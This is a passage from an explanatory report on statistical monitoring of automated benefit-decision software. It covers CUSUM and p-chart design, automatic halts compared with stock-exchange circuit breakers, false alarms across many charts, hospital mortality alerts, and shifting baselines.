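| 3.1 | Reviewers reopen 100 recent refusals | 33 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 1.5 days |
| 5.0 | A caseworker confirms every refusal before it takes effect | 280 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 2.5 days |
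| 6.0 | The software stops refusing claims | 755 weeks | 9.3 weeks | 3 days |

When the refusal rate has risen to 11 per cent, the fault causes about 10 of every 110 refusals, so reviewers should find about nine of them in their sample of 100. If those nine involve the same rule, the agency can repair it weeks before the chart reaches the halt level. During the second stage, the chart should plot the refusals that the software proposes. If it plotted only those that caseworkers confirmed, their corrections would lower the rate and hide the fault.

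MOSS has two levels of signal. Under NHS England's procedures, the maternity unit's leaders must carry out a safety check after either signal, and a named board executive must approve it within eight working days. After a red signal, someone from outside the hospital trust must also challenge the findings before the executive approves them. Neither signal closes a unit, and NHS England says that a signal doesn't necessarily mean the service is unsafe. An agency can stop software more readily than a hospital can close a labour ward, but it could still copy the use of an outside reviewer, who is less likely to accept a convenient explanation.

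### Automatic halts and officials' decisions

The main argument for an automatic halt is speed. If a fault causes 10 wrongful refusals a week, waiting eight working days for an official's decision means about 16 more people are wrongly refused. If the fault doubles the refusal rate, the same wait affects about 160. An automatic halt also works at night and on holidays. It doesn't depend on an official's willingness to announce a failure, or on people who may be slow to act after many false alarms.

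An official can consider things the chart can't measure, such as a change in the law that explains a rise in refusals. The official can also judge whether caseworkers can take over the decisions that week. If they can't, people whom the system would have paid on time may go unpaid during a halt.

A published automatic trigger could also attract abuse. With the threshold at 6, about 70 hopeless applications in one week would halt refusals at the invented agency. People planning fraud might have a reason to send such applications if the software then kept approving claims while overworked staff checked the rest. An official who looked at the applications would probably notice the abuse.

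These arguments favour different arrangements for different faults. For a large jump, the software could automatically hold back its refusals for a day or two, and a named official would have to give written reasons to release them. If nobody acted, the hold would stay in place. For a slow rise that has taken the chart weeks to detect, waiting another day for an official's decision affects only a couple more people. The official's judgement is also more useful for small rises, which are more likely to have an innocent explanation.

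### What happened when stock exchanges tried it

US stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, known as "circuit breakers", in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6 per cent in one day in October 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by representatives of the exchanges with advisers from trading and investment firms, describes how often the levels that trigger a halt have changed since then.

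The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent. By October 1997 the first trigger was 350 points, but the index had risen so much over the previous decade that this was only 4.54 per cent. When the index fell that far, trading stopped for half an hour. Prices continued to fall after it resumed, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, concluded that the levels were much too low. The exchanges switched to percentages and raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. In May 2010 the index fell about 9 per cent within 15 minutes without reaching any of them. The exchanges then lowered the triggers to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in a broader index, the S&P 500.

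The 7 per cent trigger stopped trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. More than 9,000 securities halted on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Staff at the futures exchange CME halted its trading by hand after a conference call. They took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

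The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents exchanges worldwide, also judged them effective in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The halt mechanism clearly worked, but its calming effect is less certain, because nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts, and both studies come from bodies with an interest in the answer. The index fell further after all four halts, and was down as much as 12.18 per cent on 16 March. It never fell by 13 per cent, so those events tested only the lowest level.

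China's stock market circuit breaker took effect at the start of January 2016 and lasted four days. A 5 per cent move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move stopped it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The first pause came shortly after 1 p.m. on 4 January, and prices plunged again when trading resumed, which closed the market (CFA Institute, *China’s Circuit Breaker*, 2016). On 7 January the market closed for the day within about half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) calls it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

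Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for China's securities regulator, who said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the slump but that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive. Analysts told Fortune that the triggers were too low and too close together. One explanation is a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect the next trigger to lock them in. The American triggers of 1997 were also too close together, with only 200 points between the first halt and the one that closed the market. The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7 and 13 per cent levels in March 2020.

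Expecting a halt could lead an agency's managers to change when refusals are sent. If a halt would make them miss a processing target, they might delay a batch of refusals to stay below the trigger, or send a batch early before the system stops. Charting refusals by the date the software made each decision, rather than the date of the letter, would make both tactics easier to see. The danger hardly applies to benefit claimants, because they don't cause refusals by expecting a halt.

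If the review and halt levels are too close together, the system halts before anyone has finished the review, and the review level serves no purpose. The stock exchanges test their circuit breakers four times a year. According to the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange's revised rule also requires the exchanges to give the regulator a report with an analysis and recommendations after any halt. An agency could easily adopt both practices.

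The exchanges' 15-minute limit is a poor model for agencies. A pause gives traders time to absorb news and place new orders, so trading may be calmer when it resumes, but a miscoded benefit rule stays wrong until someone repairs it. The exchanges also measure each fall from the previous day's close, so a market that lost 6 per cent every day for a week would never trigger a halt. An agency that compared each week only with the one before would miss a slow fault in the same way.

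### Restarting

An agency should therefore restart its software only when it meets stated conditions. The most basic is that someone has found the cause and can reproduce the error with old cases. The repaired software should then decide those cases again, along with a fresh sample that reviewers have decided by hand. If reviewers read 300 of its refusals and find no errors, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its refusals are wrong. At the invented agency, 300 refusals is about three weeks' worth. The agency should also have listed the people the fault affected and started restoring their payments, because this work easily loses urgency once the system is running again.

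Restarting with a small share of cases limits the damage if the repair has failed. HMRC used a cap when it restarted its Child Benefit checks. However, the chart detects changes slowly when there are few cases. At 100 decisions a week instead of 1,000, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would take about 75 weeks to detect a rise to 11 per cent. Reviewers should therefore read every refusal during this stage, about ten a week, and the agency can return to full volume once they have read enough.

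The running total also needs a new starting point. MOSS resets its chart after a red signal so it can detect another increase quickly, but NHS England's *Annex 3* warns that a reset doesn't mean the safety problem is solved. An agency can allow for this by restarting the total halfway to the threshold, which statisticians call a head start. With a threshold of 5.0 and full volume, this cuts the average time to detect a failed repair from 7.5 weeks to about 4.5. If the repair has worked, the average time to the next false halt falls only from about 280 weeks to 263.

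A four-week halt of the whole stream leaves a backlog of 4,000 cases, which can itself cause a false signal if the difficult ones reach the software together. The agency can chart the backlog separately and release it over several weeks. It also needs a deadline for deciding on alternatives, such as hiring more caseworkers or making provisional payments, so that claimants don't wait indefinitely if the repair takes too long.

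Someone who doesn't run the system should approve the restart, because its managers have the strongest incentive to believe that the problem is over. If the investigation finds no fault, that person should be able to approve the restart quickly without changing the threshold. An agency that designed its chart to give a false halt every 280 weeks on average should expect one eventually, and raising the threshold after the first would make every later fault last longer. But if there are three false halts in two years, the agency should check its baseline and assumptions before it restarts the system, because the expected number in that time is about 0.4 and the probability of three or more is below 1 per cent.

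## False alarms when many charts run at once

An agency that splits its decisions by rule, region and claimant group can easily end up with 200 control charts. If it updates each chart weekly, it plots 10,400 points a year. Three-sigma limits have a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent, so the agency should expect about 28 false signals a year, or one every 13 days. An agency with only one chart, by contrast, should worry if it has three false halts in two years.

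The average stays at 28 even if the charts rise and fall together, but the signals then come in clusters. The charts for new claims, for self-employed people and for Wales include many of the same cases, so one unusual week among a few hundred claimants can set off all three.

### What wider limits cost

An agency that watches only for rises has 14 false signals a year instead of 28. To reduce that to one, it has to cut the chance of a false signal at each point to 1 in 10,400, which means moving the upper limit from 3 to 3.73 standard deviations. The next table shows the effect on detection if each chart covers 1,000 decisions a week with a normal refusal rate of 10 per cent. It uses the CUSUM designed for a rise to 11 per cent.

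| Chart | False signals a year on 200 charts | Weeks to detect a rise to 11% | Weeks to detect a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-chart, limit at 3 standard deviations | 14 | 32 | 4.9 |
| p-chart, limit at 3.73 | 1 | 194 | 15 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6.0 | 14 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| CUSUM, threshold 8.6 | 1 | 14 | 5.1 |

With the wider limit, the p-chart takes almost four years to detect the small rise. The CUSUM takes only about five weeks longer than before, because its delay depends on the logarithm of the time between false alarms. An agency therefore gains more from using CUSUMs as it runs more charts, although the extra five weeks still mean about 49 more wrongful refusals for each fault. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, report that no method with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM, if the data are independent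 and the analyst knows the rates before and after the change.

### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

Investigators will probably care more about how often an alarm is real than about the number of false alarms. Suppose the 200 charts cover a system that develops two real faults a year, and the charts catch both. Then 2 signals in 16 are real if there are 14 false signals a year, and two in three are real if there is one. To make nine in ten real, the agency could allow only one false signal every four and a half years across all its charts. That requires a CUSUM threshold of about 10.1, which increases the delay in detecting a rise to 11 per cent to 17 weeks.

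If real faults are rarer, even a strict threshold gives mostly false alarms. With one real fault every five years and one false signal a year, 83 per cent of signals are false. An investigator would then have about a 50 per cent chance of finding no real fault in four investigations in a row, even though the charts were working as designed.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of signals that are false. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) estimates this rate for HealthGrades, a US service that rates hospitals. HealthGrades gave its lowest rating to hospitals whose results fell below a central 90 per cent range, and 10 to 15 per cent of hospitals received it. Since 5 per cent would fall below that range by chance, between a third and a half of the lowest ratings were probably false.

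Analysts can also choose the false discovery rate in advance, using a method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. For each chart, the analyst works out a p-value, the chance of a result at least this high if the process hasn't changed. The analyst ranks the p-values from the smallest up and gives each a cut-off, which is its rank multiplied by the tolerated false discovery rate and divided by the number of charts. The last p-value below its own cut-off counts as a signal, and so do all the smaller ones. These are invented figures for one week, with 200 charts and a tolerated rate of 10 per cent:

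| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0019 | 0.0120 |
| Cut-off | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |

If all the higher-ranked charts also miss their cut-offs, four charts signal. A fixed cut-off of 0.0005 for every chart, which limits the chance of any false signal that week to about 10 per cent, would have flagged only two. The method becomes more lenient when several charts look unusual together, which suits an agency because one faulty software release may break several rules on the same day.

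However, the guarantee covers only one week at a time. When nothing is wrong, the method still gives at least one false signal in up to 10 per cent of weeks. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any method with a finite average time to a false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100 per cent. If nothing is wrong and someone stops monitoring at the first alarm, every discovery they report is false, however long the alarm took to arrive.

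One proposal is to limit the ratio of the error to the expected length of monitoring, a measure called "error over patience". An agency that expects to monitor for 52 weeks and accepts a false discovery rate of 10 per cent would set the limit at 0.10/52 per week. This limit also ensures that a sound system runs for at least 520 weeks on average before any chart signals.

In *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*, Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004) controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false, when analysing annual deaths at 169 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run National Health Service hospitals. The Care Quality Commission, England's health and social care regulator, later needed thresholds for a system that could scan about 200,000 CUSUMs. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, some of whom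 worked there, found it difficult to justify to a general audience cut-offs that changed with the data. In their experience, keeping the false discovery rate below 10 per cent usually led to a p-value threshold near 0.001, so the regulator fixed the threshold at that level. A benefits agency would have the same trouble explaining why a refusal rate that counted as a signal in March did not count in April, when the other charts showed fewer unusual results.

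The regulator's system gave about 30 alerts a quarter. At a p-value of 0.001, chance alone would put about 200 of 200,000 charts over the threshold, so the number of charts in real use was probably much smaller. The regulator pooled patient groups with few cases, and its staff checked each alert before contacting a hospital. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they raised 42 with the trust concerned.

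### Alerts about deaths in English hospitals

Imperial College London created the best-documented public system of this kind. In 2007 it began running monthly risk-adjusted CUSUMs of patient deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust in England. Each chart's threshold gives it a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm over 12 months. The simulation method in *Predicting the false alarm rate in multi‐institution mortality monitoring* makes this possible by adjusting the threshold for a hospital's number of patients and their expected death rate.

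About 135 trusts have some 16,500 charts between them, so even this strict threshold allows about 17 false alarms a year. A more usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per chart would allow more than 800. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, estimate that chance may explain 49 of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013, or 19 per cent. They warn that the true share could be higher, because the estimate assumes that all trusts have the same underlying death rate. Errors in hospital records or unusually ill patients can also push a chart over its threshold, so the other 81 per cent are not all cases of poor care.

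Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Imperial sent 654 of them to trusts and withheld the rest, mostly because they involved few expected deaths or repeated a recent alert. By then 134 of 154 trusts had received at least one. The researchers also read the CQC's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC had asked the trust to investigate 154 of these, with the following results:

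| What the trust reported | Alerts | Share of the 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 106 | 69% |
| Problems with the coding of diagnoses | 77 | 50% |
| Failings in care that may have affected outcomes | 38 | 25% |
| No improvement needed, or only an unusual mix of patients | 20 | 13% |

One alert could have several findings. Nobody examined similar patients at hospitals that had not received an alert, so the 69 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks beside the estimate that a fifth of alerts were due to chance. Staff who know that a chart has signalled are also likely to look harder for mistakes. Cecil and colleagues cite other research in which about 5 per cent of hospital deaths were judged potentially avoidable, with such deaths found at every hospital sampled. The typical review after an alert covered 24 patients. At that rate, the files of 24 randomly chosen patients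 who had died would have about a 71 per cent chance of including at least one potentially avoidable death.

Trusts reported problems in care in 52 per cent of cases where they had received repeated alerts for the same condition within a year, against 75 per cent for single alerts. One would expect the opposite if repeated alerts meant a persistent fault. Marang-van de Mheen, Abel and Shojania (2018), in *Mortality alerts, actions taken and declining mortality*, suggest that a death rate slightly above average for a long time could trigger several alerts without any serious failing. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were only 27 cases of repeated alerts.

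Hospital staff reviewed 3,856 sets of patient notes to investigate the alerts from 2011 to 2013, and a typical investigation that included a review of notes took a year.

### Why deaths fell after an alert

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues studied 172 chart alerts with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the level and trend afterwards. The ratio of actual to expected deaths rose by 5 per cent a month in the year before the alert, then fell by 61 per cent over nine months. Within 18 months it reached the level expected for those patients.

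The fall came too early for the alerts to have caused all of it. Imperial's letters typically reached the trust 15 weeks after the chart crossed its threshold, but a version of the analysis with no time lag already showed a drop of 38 per cent. Some hospitals may have noticed the rise themselves and acted. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain so large a fall, because hospitals have few ways to cut deaths that quickly from conditions such as sepsis, the most common subject of the alerts. They consider regression to the mean more plausible, because a chart signals after a run of unusually bad figures and ordinary figures usually follow.

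The same illusion could easily mislead a benefits agency. When the CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 10 to 11 per cent gives a false alarm, refusals average about 11 per cent during the climb to the threshold, just as they would with a real fault. In the following weeks they average 10 per cent again. If programmers changed something in between, they would appear to have repaired a fault. A fall in the rate is therefore no substitute for reproducing the error with old cases.

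*Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts* (Aylin, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) combined these statistics with surveys, interviews and hospital visits. Trusts considered the alerts a useful focus for dealing with high death rates. The alerts were also associated with overcrowding, staffing levels and patient satisfaction, which is some evidence that they reflect more than chance. Most of the hospitals visited were already working on related problems, so the evaluation couldn't separate the effect of the alerts from that of existing plans. Imperial's own researchers led all three studies, and a company that sells hospital data analysis partly funds their unit, although outside researchers also took part.

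### Mid Staffordshire

The system's best-known success is helping to expose Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where a public inquiry later found serious failures in care. From mid-2007, both the Imperial charts and those of the Healthcare Commission, the CQC's predecessor, signalled at the trust for various conditions. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the trust repeatedly blamed the signals on how it coded diagnoses. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and found a sustained excess of deaths, particularly among emergency patients.

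Several alerts at one trust are much stronger evidence than the same number scattered around the country. With 122 charts, an average trust should have a false alarm about every eight years. If the charts were independent, three false alarms in a year at the same trust would happen somewhere in England only about once every 27 years. But the charts are not independent, because a hospital's coding habits affect all of them. A cluster of alerts therefore points to a common cause but doesn't show whether that cause is bad records or bad care.

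The trust's explanation was believable, as later investigations found coding problems in half of all cases. The trust can easily test it by correcting the records and running the chart again. Cecil and colleagues did a similar check for heart attacks and sepsis, where most trusts had changed their data after an alert. The corrections raised the ratio of actual to expected deaths by 1 to 5 per cent, so coding did not explain the excess deaths. When managers at a benefits agency blame a signal on late data or a new type of case, investigators should remove those cases and recalculate the chart before closing the investigation.

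### The family doctors flagged alongside Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. The public inquiry into his crimes asked researchers at Imperial to find out whether routine monitoring could detect another such murderer. *Following Shipman* (2003) describes their pilot, which ran CUSUMs on annual deaths from 1993 to 1999 in five health authorities. Of 1,009 doctors, 33 crossed the threshold, including Shipman, though he was not the most extreme.

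In a version designed to detect only very large increases, the charts flagged 12 doctors, including Shipman. The other 11 signals had nothing to do with murder. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) report in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that a high proportion of deaths in care homes probably explained them. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so the same charts used nationally might have flagged about 320 of them, or nearly 900 at the lower threshold.

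Five of the 11 GPs worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) found that death rates among these GPs' patients were between 45 and 139 per cent above the local average after adjustment for age and sex. More than a third of the deaths had occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor clinical practice. In 39 cases the records contained too little information for either doctor to say whether they would have signed the death certificate. The investigation cost several thousand pounds.

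Nursing homes are a good explanation for the number of deaths, but Billett and colleagues point out that care in those homes may be poor. Similarly, an office may refuse many claims because it serves people with irregular earnings, but its software may also handle those earnings wrongly.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to run fewer charts. With 20 charts instead of 200, the expected number of false signals falls from 28 a year to about three. Evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which the British government set up after a nurse was convicted of murdering babies in her care, included a recommendation to monitor only a small number of critical outcomes that poor care is likely to cause and known medical conditions are unlikely to cause. A benefits agency could likewise favour measures that software faults often change but that seasons, publicity or the mix of applicants seldom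 affect.

### Drift detectors in simulated monitoring

Engineers who maintain machine-learning models have a similar problem. They use drift detectors, programs that compare each day's input data with a reference set and raise an alarm if the two differ. A model may have dozens of inputs, and the detectors may check all of them every day.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five detectors on the Adult Income dataset, a public dataset with 14 columns of records about American adults. In simulated 30-day periods, Singh drew each day's batch from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each test five times and also measured how often the detectors detected a real change, a gradual 20-year shift in people's ages.

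| Detector | False alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Share of days with an alarm during the age shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population Stability Index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Classifier that tries to tell new data from old | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |

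The Population Stability Index (PSI), which lenders often use, sorts the values of an input into bands, usually ten. If *eᵢ* is the share of reference records in band *i* and *aᵢ* the share of new ones, the index is the sum of (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*) over all bands. The usual alarm level is 0.2, whatever the number of records. With only 50 records in ten bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.18, so at least one of the 14 inputs is almost certain to exceed 0.2. With 500 records, that average falls to about 0.02. Singh saw no false alarms in batches of 300 or more. The false alarms in small batches come from using the same alarm level for every sample size, which control limits avoid by adjusting for sample size.

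The low figures for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single input, are harder to trust. A single test at the 5 per cent level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If any one of fourteen independent tests can raise an alarm, there should be false alarms on about 15 of those days. Singh reports fewer than one, so the program probably required more than one failed test to raise an alarm. Singh also states that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. An agency should therefore measure a detector's false alarms on its own past data before relying on it.

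A low false alarm rate is not enough to recommend a test. The maximum mean discrepancy test, which compares whole records instead of one input at a time, raised almost no false alarms but also missed the age shift every time.

### Investigators' time and alarm fatigue

Most false alarms never lead to a needless halt, but each one takes investigators' time. Suppose an investigation takes one analyst two weeks and the analyst works 45 weeks a year. If 200 charts produce 28 false signals and two real ones in a year, the agency has 60 weeks of work for 45 weeks of staff time, which leaves a 15-week backlog at the end of the year. A fault that a CUSUM detects in nine weeks then runs for another 15 before anyone looks at it, and at 10 wrongful refusals a week, 150 more people are wrongly refused. Investigating the largest signals first would protect against disasters, but small faults would wait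 even longer.

Repeated false alarms may also cause alarm fatigue, in which investigators stop taking alarms seriously. Singh warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable monitoring signals, but the simulation included no engineers, so it couldn't measure this. Imperial chose its strict threshold partly because its researchers expected frequent false alarms to erode confidence in the system. An agency could watch for fatigue by recording how long each investigation takes and what the investigators checked. If the usual time falls from two weeks to two days while the signals stay much the same, staff are probably closing cases without reading the files.

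However, an investigation can find real problems even when chance set off the alarm. The West Sussex doctors had done nothing to cause the extra deaths, but the review found poor record-keeping. Hospitals identified no problem with care after 48 alerts, but they still drew up improvement plans after 28 of them, often to correct their coding. A manager might therefore regard a false alarm every fortnight as a regular inspection.

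That argument supports regular inspections more than frequent false alarms. An agency already needs to reopen random files to measure its error rate, and it can do so without waiting for a chart to signal. Files selected by false alarms come from whichever group had an unlucky week, and staff who expected to find a fault may resent the wasted effort. The agency can still make use of a false alarm if it draws the files at random from the stream that signalled.

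## Baselines that move

A refusal rate can rise for months without any fault in the software. When the ordinary rate moves away from a control chart's baseline, the chart begins to signal and someone has to find out why. An agency can stop these signals by updating the baseline, but it may then miss a fault that grows slowly.

### Why a refusal rate drifts

Faults spread slowly when agencies introduce software gradually. Suppose an agency's current software refuses 10 per cent of claims and a faulty new version refuses 15 per cent. If the agency moves 1 per cent of its cases to the new version each week, the overall refusal rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a week and reaches 15 per cent after 100 weeks. A faulty data match that runs only when claims come up for renewal spreads similarly.

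Four harmless causes can produce the same line on a chart, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart.

| Cause | Usual pattern | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Repeats at the same time each year | The same weeks in earlier years |
| Economy | Changes over months, often in many places at once | Other agencies, or regions with different job losses |
| Law or policy | Starts on a known date | Similar cases under the old and new rules |
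| Who applies | The total changes but rates within groups do not | Groups of similar claimants |
| Spreading fault | Rates rise within groups with no outside cause | Old cases run through the current software |

The last comparison is the most useful. If the current software decides the same set of old cases every month, the season, the economy and new applicants can't affect the results. Extra refusals must come from a change in the rules or the software. The test misses a failing data feed because the old cases keep their original data, so reviewers still have to reopen some recent files.

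Policy changes can distort comparisons made years later. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which examines how large Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay, reports that Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals grew by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022. But Humana had relaxed some of its approval requirements during the Covid-19 emergency. Its denial rate fell from 57.3 per cent in 2019 to 39.9 per cent in 2020, then reached 61.4 per cent in 2022, only 7 per cent higher than in 2019.

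### Fixed, rolling and modelled baselines

A fixed baseline stays the same until someone changes it. Slow rises show clearly against it, but every seasonal change also appears as a possible fault. If the refusal rate rises from 10 to 11 per cent each winter, a CUSUM designed to detect a rise of that size will signal in most winters, after about nine weeks.

A rolling baseline is an average of recent figures, such as those from the previous 12 weeks, so it follows every lasting change, whatever the cause. For drift detectors that average all the data so far, Franck and colleagues think it more reasonable to leave out the newest observation, as "self-starting" control charts usually do. They also mention a software package with a "forgetting factor" of 0.9999, which favours new observations, but they find it unclear how to use it. If each decision's weight in the baseline shrank by that factor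 with every later decision, it would halve after about 6,900 decisions, or about seven weeks at 1,000 decisions a week.

A modelled baseline is a separate prediction for each week, based on known influences such as the season. Woodall describes a CUSUM for counts that uses such predictions by subtracting the expected count from the observed count, dividing the difference by the expected standard deviation and adding up the results. If an agency with 1,000 decisions a week expects to refuse 12 per cent of claims in January and 10 per cent in June, 130 refusals in a week is about one standard deviation above expectation in January and more than three above it in June. A modelled baseline follows only the influences that the analyst includes, so a slow fault will not shift it unless one of those influences happens to rise with the fault.

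### How a rolling baseline hides a slow rise

Suppose the agency whose refusal rate rises by 0.05 points a week makes 1,000 decisions a week. It compares each week's refusal rate with the average of the previous 12 weeks. Those weeks are 6.5 weeks old on average, so the baseline trails the current rate by 6.5 × 0.05, or about 0.33 points. The upper three-sigma limit is about 2.85 points above the baseline, so a week's rate crosses it only if random variation adds more than about 2.52 points.

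Chance variation gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of 0.95 points and the 12-week average a standard deviation of 0.27 points. The difference between them therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.95² + 0.27²), or 0.99 points. A gap of 2.52 points is 2.55 standard deviations, so each week has about a 0.5 per cent chance of signalling. On a steady process, the same chart has a 0.2 per cent chance each week of falsely signalling a rise.

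The chance of at least one signal over two years is about 40 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if nothing had changed. Even if the chart signals, the next week will probably look normal, so an investigator may well treat the signal as a false alarm.

Both a CUSUM and an ordinary p-chart do far better with a baseline fixed at 10 per cent. This table uses the CUSUM designed for a rise to 11 per cent, with a threshold of 6:

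| Chart | Baseline | When it signals the rise | Extra refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Fixed at 10% | After about 20 weeks | About 110 |
| p-chart | Fixed at 10% | After about 28 weeks | About 220 |
| p-chart | Previous 12 weeks | 40% chance within two years | About 2,700 if it never signals |

The choice of baseline matters much more here than the choice of chart. A CUSUM with the rolling baseline would also fail, because its running total tends to climb only when the refusal rate exceeds the baseline by more than about half a point, and the gap stays at 0.33 points however long the fault lasts.

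A longer window helps detect this fault but not slower ones. If the rate rises by *r* points a week, an average of the previous *k* weeks trails it by *r*(*k* + 1)/2. A 52-week average would trail the rise described above by 1.3 points, giving the chart about a 5 per cent chance of signalling each week. But a rise a quarter as fast would again leave a gap of only 0.33 points.

### Seasonal baselines in disease surveillance

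Woodall notes that surveillance of infectious diseases often relies on time-series models because the diseases are strongly seasonal. A well-known method published by Paddy Farrington and colleagues in 1996 looks for outbreaks in weekly laboratory reports from England and Wales. It predicts the current week's count for an organism with a regression on 35 past weeks, which are the same week in each of the past five years and the three weeks on either side. The regression includes a trend if the data support one. The method allows for overdispersion and flags the organism if the count passes an upper threshold.

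Past outbreaks would raise the prediction and hide new ones, so the method gives unusually high weeks less weight. The weight falls with the square of the week's distance from its predicted value, so a week four standard deviations above that value counts about a sixteenth as much as an ordinary week. Nobody has to decide which past weeks were outbreaks, which helps when a system checks hundreds of organisms.

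In 2013 Angela Noufaily, Farrington and others revised the method to reduce false alarms. The original gave less weight to weeks more than about one standard deviation high. Roughly 16 per cent of ordinary weeks exceed that level by chance, so discounting them made the predictions too low. The revision discounts only weeks more than 2.58 standard deviations high, or about 0.5 per cent of ordinary weeks. It also uses data from the whole year with seasonal terms, always includes a trend, and leaves out the latest 26 weeks so that a current outbreak can't raise its own baseline. Noufaily and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data and then ran them in parallel on real reports. The revision raised far fewer alarms and still detected outbreaks well overall.

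An agency with several years of data could copy the seasonal terms, the weighting and the 26-week gap. The trend term is riskier. It suits a laboratory system that looks for sudden outbreaks on top of long-term growth in reporting. But if a spreading fault has steadily raised refusals at a benefits agency for two years, a fitted trend will project that rise forward, and next month's higher rate will look normal. An agency that wants to detect slow faults should leave the trend out.

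### Baselines that already contain the fault

A fault that begins during the baseline period slows later detection. Suppose the agency estimates its baseline from 25 weeks of data, and a fault raised the refusal rate from 10 to 11 per cent in the last ten weeks. The estimated baseline is then 10.4 per cent. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise of one percentage point above that takes about 23 weeks to signal the continuing fault, instead of nine with a baseline of 10 per cent. If the fault was present in all 25 weeks, the baseline is 11 per cent and the chart gives only false alarms, as it would for a system that was wrong from launch.

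Woodall recommends change-point methods over CUSUMs for checking a baseline. The analyst splits the period at each week in turn, compares the rates before and after, and looks for the largest difference. In this example the two parts differ by one percentage point, or about 2.5 standard errors. After trying 24 dates, the analyst could easily get a difference that large by chance, so the check would often miss the fault. The baseline needs more data, or reviewers need to reopen some of the files behind it.

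In *Statistical Process Control Charts for Public Health Monitoring*, Schuh and Canham-Chervak (2014) charted US Army injury records from 2007 to 2013. Injuries at Fort Bragg were above the control limit in the first quarter of 2012. Schuh and Canham-Chervak kept that quarter in the baseline because nobody could find the cause. An agency should do the same with unexplained bad weeks, since deleting them all makes the baseline too low and produces many false alarms.

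At four Army training bases, injury rates fell steadily throughout the 28 quarters of the baseline, so the baseline average was higher than the rate at the end of the period. If injuries began to rise, the chart could take a long time to show it, because the new points would start well below the centre line. Analysts should check for a trend before they average several years of data.

### Short baselines after a launch

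Schuh and Canham-Chervak allow analysts to use provisional limits, and refine them as data arrive, until a new system has produced the usual 20 to 25 data points. These limits can be badly wrong. If the true refusal rate is 10 per cent, an estimate based on four weeks of 1,000 decisions each has a standard error of 0.47 percentage points.

If the estimate is too low by that amount, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 35 weeks instead of every 741. If it is too high by the same amount, the chart takes about 30 weeks instead of nine to detect a rise to 11 per cent. There is roughly a one in six chance of an error at least this large in each direction.

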